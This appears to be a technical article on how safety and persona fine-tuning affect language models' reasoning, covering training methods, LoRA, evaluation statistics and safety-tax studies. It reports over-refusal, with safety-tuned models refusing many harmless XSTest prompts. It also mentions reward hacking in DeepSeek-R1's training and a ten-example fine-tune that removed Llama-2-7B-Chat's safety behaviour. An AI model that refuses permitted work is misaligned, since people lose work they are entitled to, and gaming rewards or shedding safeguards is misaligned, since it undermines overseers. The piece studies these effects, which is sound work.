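# Preserving reasoning ability when fine-tuning language models for alignment or persona

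## Fine-tuning and the skills it can damage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or keep to a persona, meaning a set of traits, tone and manner that stays stable across conversations. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model uses for algebra and programming, so its accuracy on those tasks can fall. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any loss of general ability that comes from training a model to behave as intended. One part of the alignment tax is the safety tax, the loss of reasoning accuracy from safety training.

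Both stem from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives a clear example. A model with 1.3 billion weights solved 12.2% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Training on 400 billion tokens of code raised that to 25.0%, and a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics brought it back to 12.2%. When the researchers mixed the code and mathematics in a single stage, the model reached 29.3%. However, it solved only 17.6% of the school problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 21.9% after training on code and then mathematics. Few fine-tuning runs come near 150 billion tokens, so a safety run is unlikely to cause losses this large. But the choice between training in sequence and training on a mixture comes up often.

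### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which was heavy in mathematics and code and already included some instructions and worked reasoning, and then a stage on long documents. These stages produced a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training turned it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For the model with 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

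A reasoning model learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce this behaviour. DeepSeek rewarded a base model for giving correct final answers and following a fixed format, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model mixed English with Chinese and was weak at writing and general questions. For the released version, DeepSeek therefore started with fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

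DeepSeek added safety training in that last round. It had trained a separate model to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and the score became part of the reward. The round lasted 1,700 steps, but general instructions and preference scores were included only in the final 400, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the responses getting better. The same round also rewarded correct mathematics and code, so reasoning training continued alongside safety training. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, accepting slightly lower performance in exchange for readability.

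Reports from 2026 mostly keep to this order. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) and *Rufus-Air* (2026) both describe reasoning as the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the ZAYA1 recipe adds rewards for preferences and instruction following afterwards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes training one expert model for reasoning and long tasks and another for alignment, then distilling the two into a single model. Safety can also be built in during pretraining, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines how to pass it on to other models.

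Persona training has no comparably settled place in the training sequence. Some of a model's manner comes from the first fine-tuning examples, as with DeepSeek's conversational ones. But anyone who gives a released model a new character does so after all the developer's training stages, and no reasoning training follows to repair any damage to its reasoning.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. A training item is a prompt and one response. The prompt might ask how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the response might decline and suggest a locksmith for anyone locked out of their own. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

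L = −Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the model assigns and the sum runs over the tokens of the response.

The other two methods need a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gave two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is then 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51, so the direction matters. A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β, which sets the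 penalty's strength, and adds the result to the loss.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. An item for a friendly persona could be the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" with a warm, clear explanation as the preferred response y⁺ and a curt one as the rejected response y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to maximise a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀. The best possible model for that aim has a known form:

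π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and the loss needs no separate reward model:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training begins, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the warm answer and halving that of the curt one lowers the loss to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

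Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is reinforcement learning with group-normalised rewards. An item is a question and a way to score answers: "What is 17 × 24?", say, with a program that checks for 408. The model writes a group of answers, and each receives an advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less so. It clips the change to limit how far one batch can move the model, and subtracts a KL penalty. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group affects the model only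 through the KL penalty. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does not use this network, so it holds two sets of model weights in memory instead of three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

*DeepSeekMath* also describes all these methods with one formula. For every token in a text, each method computes the change in weights that would make the token more probable, multiplies it by a coefficient, and averages the results. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from outside the model. In DPO it is positive for preferred text and negative for rejected text. In GRPO it depends on the advantage, and the text is on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained.

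### What a training step does to another skill

The gradient g of a loss gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction, to θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

Now take two losses, one for safety and one for reasoning, with gradients g_safe and g_reason. A step on the safety loss changes the reasoning loss by approximately

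−η (g_reason · g_safe),

where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive dot product means that the safety step helps reasoning as well. A negative one means conflict. With only two weights, g_safe = (1, −2) and g_reason = (2, 2), the dot product is 2 − 4 = −2, and a step with η = 0.01 raises the reasoning loss by about 0.02. At zero the two gradients are perpendicular and the step leaves reasoning alone, to a first approximation. The approximation weakens as steps grow or accumulate. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient, so the actual step can conflict with reasoning even where the raw gradient does not.

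### Rank, singular values and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, since every output is a multiple of (1, 2). For the input (2, −1), the output is (0, 0).

Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple pieces, W = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vᵢ are perpendicular input directions, the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular value sᵢ is the factor by which W stretches vᵢ when mapping it to the direction uᵢ. The example has singular values 5 and 0. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the largest singular values correspond to the directions on which the matrix acts most strongly.

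Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes use of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each chosen matrix W and learn only a correction built from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, and the constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add the correction to W and run the model at its original speed.

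Low-rank adaptation with rank r trains r(d + k) parameters for each d × k matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a typical width of 4,096 and rank of 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trainable parameters, or 0.39% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to save memory and storage. On GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, they cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Any protection for old skills is a by-product. A rank-8 correction has at most eight non-zero singular values, so the corrected layer behaves exactly as before on at least 4,088 perpendicular directions in its 4,096-dimensional input space. The method does not steer the other eight away from directions that reasoning depends on, or limit how large the correction along them becomes.

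### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021) used the term "alignment tax" for the loss of performance from a very light intervention. They placed fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before every input, which in effect gave the model a persona without changing its weights. On two sets of Python problems, the prompt made the smaller models much worse, but those with 13 and 52 billion weights did somewhat better. The team also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, using a KL divergence as the loss. Both the prompt and the trained version slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada, a word-prediction test, at every model size. The team warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

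*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example responses for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used PPO to train the language model against that reward with a KL penalty. People greatly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, but scores on several public tests fell.

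The remedy was to mix in the old data. Alongside each reinforcement-learning update the team added an update on ordinary pretraining text, so that training maximised

reward − β log(π/π_SFT) + γ log π(pretraining text),

with γ at 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every training episode. This is an early case of replay, the mixing of examples of an old skill into new training. The scores below are for the models with 175 billion weights.

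| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage) | none | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | a few | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | none | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | a few | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English translation | none | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
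| French to English translation | a few | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | none | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | a few | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With a few worked examples in the prompt, the mixture recovered most or all of the loss. Without them, the score on DROP, the closest of these benchmarks to a reasoning test, stayed at little more than half its original value. Part of that gap may come from the style of the answers, because DROP is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, so a chatty reply loses points even when it is right.

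Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. On the model with 1.3 billion weights, they raised the coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and the lost scores still did not fully return. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to directly restrain changes in how the model handles other text, such as a French sentence or a passage full of figures. Later researchers tried averaging the weights of the model before and after alignment.

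Anthropic's next results were more encouraging. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Small models suffered severe "alignment taxes", meaning that their test performance fell after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average on question-answering and language tests when the prompt had no worked examples, and stayed level when it had some. Large models already specialised in Python also improved on the coding test HumanEval, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

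Size may not be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues note that they had collected the feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled what the large models already wrote but not what the small ones did. The tests also mostly covered knowledge, common sense and short completions. None of these models had gone through the reinforcement learning that produces long chains of thought. In 2025, when researchers applied safety training to models that had, reasoning accuracy fell.

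## Measuring whether reasoning has declined

Reasoning change is a model's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, on the same questions:

Δ = accuracy after − accuracy before.

A model that solved 60% of a test before safety training and 55% afterwards has a Δ of −5 percentage points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the size of the drop, or zero if accuracy rose. Averages of this tax can mislead because chance moves every score a little. A model whose reasoning has not changed will score slightly lower on some tests and slightly higher on others, and counting only the drops makes the average a loss. Reporting Δ with its sign avoids this.

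### The test procedure

Whoever does the training should first measure the original model on their own equipment as a baseline, because a published score may come from a different set-up. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open reasoning models. Changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens a model samples, could move a score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how freely the model samples unlikely tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8.

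The prompt, chat template, temperature, token limit and answer-extraction software should then stay the same for every later test. Changing the temperature between tests would mix the effect of training with the effect of the new setting. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model separately, which makes sense for ranking unrelated models but not for a before-and-after comparison. If the fine-tuned model might need a different temperature, one can run both models at a second setting.

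*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model would always answer a question correctly if that chance was above one half, and always incorrectly if it was below. This triples the part of the variance that sampling more answers per question cannot reduce.

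The token limit needs to be high enough for responses to finish. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), two small reasoning models averaged between 17,000 and 21,500 tokens per response on recent competition problems. A limit of 16,000 would cut off many of those responses. If fine-tuning made the chains of thought longer, the extra cut-offs would look like a decline in reasoning ability.

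Comparing two sets of responses from the original model before training can also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a "null test". Because the true difference is zero, any measured difference is noise, and a loss measured after training has to be larger than that to count as real.

### Why one pair of scores is not enough

Each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, should be tested for both reasoning and the new behaviour, because the final scores depend on when training happened to stop. Suppose method A ends with 95% of harmful requests refused and a Δ of −6 points, while method B ends with 80% refused and a Δ of −1. B's smaller loss may only reflect less training, and A may have had the same scores as B at an earlier checkpoint. Plotting reasoning against refusals for all the checkpoints gives a curve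 for each method, so the methods can be compared at the same refusal rate. For a persona, a score for how strongly the trait shows would replace the refusal rate.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, though for teaching new facts rather than safety or a persona. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on five general tests by an average of 28.1 points, and low-rank adaptation lowered them by 13.7. But ordinary fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the new facts by 15.2 points, compared with 5.1 for low-rank adaptation, so these results don't show which method would do less damage if both taught the model the same amount.

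Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They compared versions of low-rank adaptation by their Pareto frontiers. A method's frontier consists of the checkpoints that none of its other checkpoints beats on both safety and reasoning. This is a good way to compare methods, but a frontier tends to include checkpoints that scored well by luck, which slightly favors methods with more checkpoints. Choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and reporting their scores on another avoids this.

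### How much a small test can show

Suppose a model solves 12 of the 30 problems in one year's AIME. Its accuracy p is 0.4. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar problems:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/30) ≈ 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 22% to 58%. If one compares two such scores as though they came from separate sets of questions, the error of the difference is about 12.6 points, and only a drop of roughly 25 points would stand out from chance.

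Even that interval contains the true accuracy slightly less often than its 95% label implies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that with 100 questions, such intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an error of zero when a model gets every question right. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval instead. For 12 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 25% to 58%.

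Many researchers run the test several times and average. The authors of *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) ran AIME four times, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. This removes only some of the noise. If x is the model's chance of solving a given question and it answers each question K times, the variance of the average score is

[ Var(x) + mean of x(1 − x)/K ] / n.

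More responses per question shrink the second term, which comes from the model's randomness, but not the first, which comes from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the mean of x(1 − x) is 1/6. On 30 questions, that gives a standard error of 9.1 points with one response each and 5.9 with eight, and no number of responses would bring it below 5.3. Treating eight responses to 30 questions as 240 separate questions would wrongly give a standard error of about 3 points.

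Pairing deals with much of what remains. The original and the fine-tuned model answer the same questions, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If one subtracts the two scores question by question and computes the standard error of those differences, the shared difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, for typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy:

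| Comparison | One response per question | Many responses, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired by question | 8 points | 2–4 points |

With a single response per question, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains with a small example. The test ignores every question on which the two models agree. Suppose that after training, the model from the AIME example fails six problems it used to solve and solves no new ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all six changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Comparing 12 out of 30 with 6 out of 30 as separate scores gives a p-value of about 0.08.

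*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reasoning model solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems before safety training and 176 afterwards. It failed 16 problems it had previously solved and solved 6 it had previously failed. The evidence for a decline is borderline, with a p-value of 0.052 in a paired test and 0.088 in an unpaired test, but this does not show that reasoning was preserved. Showing that requires a separate test of whether the whole interval for Δ lies within a margin set in advance, such as 3 points.

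### What can look like lost reasoning

In 15 of those 16 lost problems, the grading program could find no final answer in the response. This is a formatting fault if the response contains a correct solution and lacks only the box around the answer, but a more serious failure if the model keeps repeating itself until the token limit. So it helps to sort both models' wrong responses, the original's included, into wrong answers, no readable answer, responses cut off at the limit, and refusals.

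The share of responses with no readable answer can be large. It rose from 6% to 45% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, after Shi and colleagues' fact training. One check is to keep the written reasoning fixed and ask again for only the final answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) applied this check in a study of self-correction, and one model's apparent gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3.

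Changing the answer format is a riskier check. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially found an apparent 3.0-point loss in common sense across all 12 fine-tuned models. When the researchers asked for a single letter instead of a long response, the loss became a 1.7-point gain, and they withdrew the claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because the model had no room to work out the answer.

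Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model refused 1.6% of these prompts, while two safety-tuned versions of it refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Questions on chemistry, biology or computer security are more likely to look dangerous than algebra problems, so refusals could account for part of a fall in science or coding scores.

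Shorter chains of thought are harder to interpret as a sign of decline. Shi and colleagues trained their models on answers averaging about 30 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the median solution then shrank from 242 words to 42, and accuracy fell by 28 points. On MMLU, where the models wrote nothing and were scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those that shortened their responses the most also tended to lose the most accuracy. These results fit a change of habit better than a loss of knowledge, although the correlation does not prove that brevity caused the failures.

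Lost factual recall can also look like lost reasoning, since many science questions require both. To tell them apart, evaluators can add the necessary facts to the prompt and ask again. If accuracy recovers, the model can still reason from the facts but had failed to recall them.

### Recovery tests and spurious forgetting

Recovery tests go further by trying to restore the lost skill with a little retraining. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and then on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The team then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred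 from another's, so retraining on one half could not teach the answers to the other. Yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies from the end. The facts were still in the weights, and the model had lost only the ability to use them for this task. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting".

They found a similar effect on safety. Ten examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, fully obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought it back to about 99%.

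Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. When they trained a small model on new facts whose answers resembled only some of the old ones, recall of the other old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any further practice, and then slowly declined. In their simplified mathematical version, the internal representations of all facts share a common component of strength α. If the new facts produce an average error gradient δ, every old representation h moves in the same direction:

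dh/dt ≈ −αδ.

A shift shared by all the old facts pushes the output towards the new answers but preserves the differences between the old facts, so it is reversible. Changes specific to single facts build up more slowly and do lasting damage. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish these two kinds of change. Both studies concern stored facts, however, and reasoning might behave differently.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) ran recovery tests on reasoning. Sheikh trained one version of a 9-billion-weight model on 579 of the model's own correct mathematics solutions, about eight times each, and another version on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both solved about 95% of 221 test problems. After twenty aggressive updates on everyday instructions, the first version fell to 59.3% and the second stayed at 94.7%. For these "forced" scores, the tester opens the model's reasoning block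 so that it has to start by reasoning. When the models could respond as they liked, neither opened the block, and the gap between them shrank from 35.4 points to 9.7. Accuracy is therefore worth measuring both ways.

Adding the word "Wait" whenever the damaged model stopped early recovered 41% of the loss. Five updates of training on mathematics solutions closed 98% of the gap between the damaged and undamaged versions. This retraining could have taught the model new mathematics, so Sheikh added two controls. The same training barely changed the undamaged version, and twenty updates on examples of reasoning with almost no mathematics repaired the damaged version just as well. The model had therefore lost mainly the habit of reasoning at length. Such a model would still give users wrong answers, but repairing it takes little training.

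### Tests with room to fall

A test is saturated when nearly every model answers nearly every question correctly. Bowyer and colleagues consider GSM8K and MMLU saturated for many models. The table shows accuracy for two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, as reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues and in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

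| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.1 ± 0.3 | – |
| AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) | 91.5 ± 2.7 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 52.3 ± 6.3 | 70 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 ± 5.9 | 66 |
| AIME 2026 | – | 71 |
| HMMT 2025 (a harder competition) | – | 45 |
| OlympiadBench | 67.3 ± 0.1 | – |
| Minerva (university-level problems) | 40.1 ± 0.4 | – |

For models of this size, OlympiadBench and Minerva can show a decline and give stable scores. AIME and HMMT can also show a decline, but each has so few problems that it makes sense to pool several years. AMC 2023 has few problems and is nearly saturated. Larger models need harder tests, and the baseline run shows which tests are hard enough.

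A nearly saturated test can still reveal a collapse, as MATH-500 did for Sheikh, but it can miss damage limited to hard problems. After Sheikh's initial reasoning training, accuracy stayed at about 95% on the MATH-500 problems but fell from 75.8% to about 70% on 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. With so few problems, that drop may be due to chance, but MATH-500 alone would have shown no sign of a decline.

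## What safety training does to reasoning

The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax* by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and tested the models' reasoning before and after. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Its developers made it by fine-tuning an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked examples of reasoning.

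The team used two sets of 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In DirectRefusal, which they built from an existing collection, every response begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other set is a sample from a dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated with a DeepSeek reasoning model for *SafeChain*. Its responses contain long reasoning, different for each request, before the refusal.

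The team trained all the model's weights on each set for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A moderation model classified the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful questions, and the harmful score below is the percentage it classified as harmful. GPQA is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean | Harmful score |
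|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers and cut mean accuracy by 30.9 points. SafeChain halved the harmful score and cut accuracy by 7.1 points.

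### How strong the two findings are

On AIME, the number of correct answers fell from 12 to 4 with DirectRefusal and from 12 to 9 with SafeChain. The paper does not report results for each problem, but the evidence for a real decline is strongest if the trained model solved no problems that the original model had missed. Under that assumption, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.008 for DirectRefusal and 0.25 for SafeChain, so even then the SafeChain result is weak evidence of a decline.

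The larger tests, GPQA and MATH-500, give clearer evidence. On GPQA, correct answers fell from 116 to 70 with DirectRefusal and to 102 with SafeChain. On MATH-500, they fell from 458 to 244 with DirectRefusal and to 437 with SafeChain. If we treat the scores as separate samples, all three DirectRefusal losses are too large to attribute to chance. For SafeChain, the p-value is about 0.16 on GPQA and 0.03 on MATH-500.

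The mean in the table is noisy because it gives 30 AIME problems as much weight as 500 MATH-500 problems. The drop in the mean has a standard error of about 4 points in both cases, so the 7.1-point loss is less than two standard errors. A better test weights every question equally. On that measure, s1.1-32B went from solving 586 of 728 questions before SafeChain to 548 afterwards, a loss of 5.2 points with a 95% interval from about 1 to 9. SafeChain probably lowered this model's accuracy, but the size of the loss is uncertain. These calculations also leave out variation between training runs, since the team reports only one run for each dataset.

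Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 55.56 to 40.40 with DirectRefusal, but only to 54.55 with SafeChain, a difference of two questions. Its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 6.3 with DirectRefusal and to 42.1 with SafeChain. LIMO-32B's accuracy fell from 49.49 to 34.85 with DirectRefusal and to 41.41 with SafeChain. Its harmful score fell from 29.5 to 1.2 with DirectRefusal but was 30.5 with SafeChain. SafeChain therefore seems to have reduced LIMO's accuracy without making it safer, though the drop in accuracy was 16 questions and could be chance.

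The team concludes that safety and reasoning trade off against each other when safety training comes last. The DirectRefusal results support this for all three models. SafeChain never brought any model near the low harmful scores that DirectRefusal achieved, so the results do not show that it sacrifices less reasoning ability for the same level of safety. The team used only supervised fine-tuning and says reinforcement learning might behave differently.

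### A second run of DirectRefusal

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained models on DirectRefusal. The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent check. On the smaller s1.1-7B, mean accuracy over four tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. On s1.1-32B, the mean fell from 68.4% to 47.0%. GPQA accuracy ended at 35.4%, as in the first study, but MATH-500 accuracy ended at 74.4% instead of 48.8%. Both studies therefore found a large loss, though its size on a particular test can differ between them.

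Some of the loss may come from grading. Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and measured 19.2% on MATH-500. Its developer's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 77.6% for the same model. Huang and colleagues measured 65.2% for Qwen-32B-instruct, while the developer gives 84.6% for what appears to be the same model. The most likely reason is that the grading software did not recognize correct answers in some formats. If so, a model whose format changed during safety training would also lose points for that change. These discrepancies also make it unsafe to conclude from the first table that DirectRefusal left s1.1-32B worse at mathematics than the assistant it was built from.

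Refusals may account for another part of the drop in reasoning scores. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered 49.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 100%, and often repeated the refusal sentence from the training data. Neither team reports how many wrong answers on the reasoning tests were refusals, unreadable answers or responses cut off at the token limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 5,000.

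### Reports of little or no loss

Two other teams trained DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses, and reported that the models kept their reasoning ability. Jiang and colleagues used the full SafeChain dataset of 40,000 examples. To build it, they took prompts from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each one five times, and kept a prompt only if a safety classifier judged all five answers safe. More than half of the remaining prompts are harmless.

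In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected DeepSeek-R1's responses to 15,000 harmful prompts, including 5,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They told the model to look for risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if it found any. They then discarded any responses that were not refusals.

| | Huang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
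|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless prompts | none | 55% | none |
| Models trained | s1.1, DeepSeek and LIMO (32B) | DeepSeek distilled (7B and 8B) | DeepSeek distilled (1.5B to 32B) |
| Epochs | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Jiang and colleagues found that SafeChain training hardly changed scores on most tests. On LiveCodeBench, which uses competitive programming problems, the 7B model went from 39.3% to 39.6% and the 8B model from 40.4% to 40.5%. On AIME, the 8B model rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. However, the team always took the model's most probable next token, which can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself. When Zhang and colleagues used random sampling instead, the original 8B model scored 50.57% on AIME and the SafeChain version scored 40.48%, a loss of 10 points rather than a gain of 27. AIME had only 30 problems,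 so that loss might be noise, and scores on the other reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The evidence suggests that SafeChain does little harm to these models' reasoning, but it doesn't show an improvement.

The safety gains were also modest. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 53.4% for the 7B model and from 46.6% to 62.3% for the 8B model.

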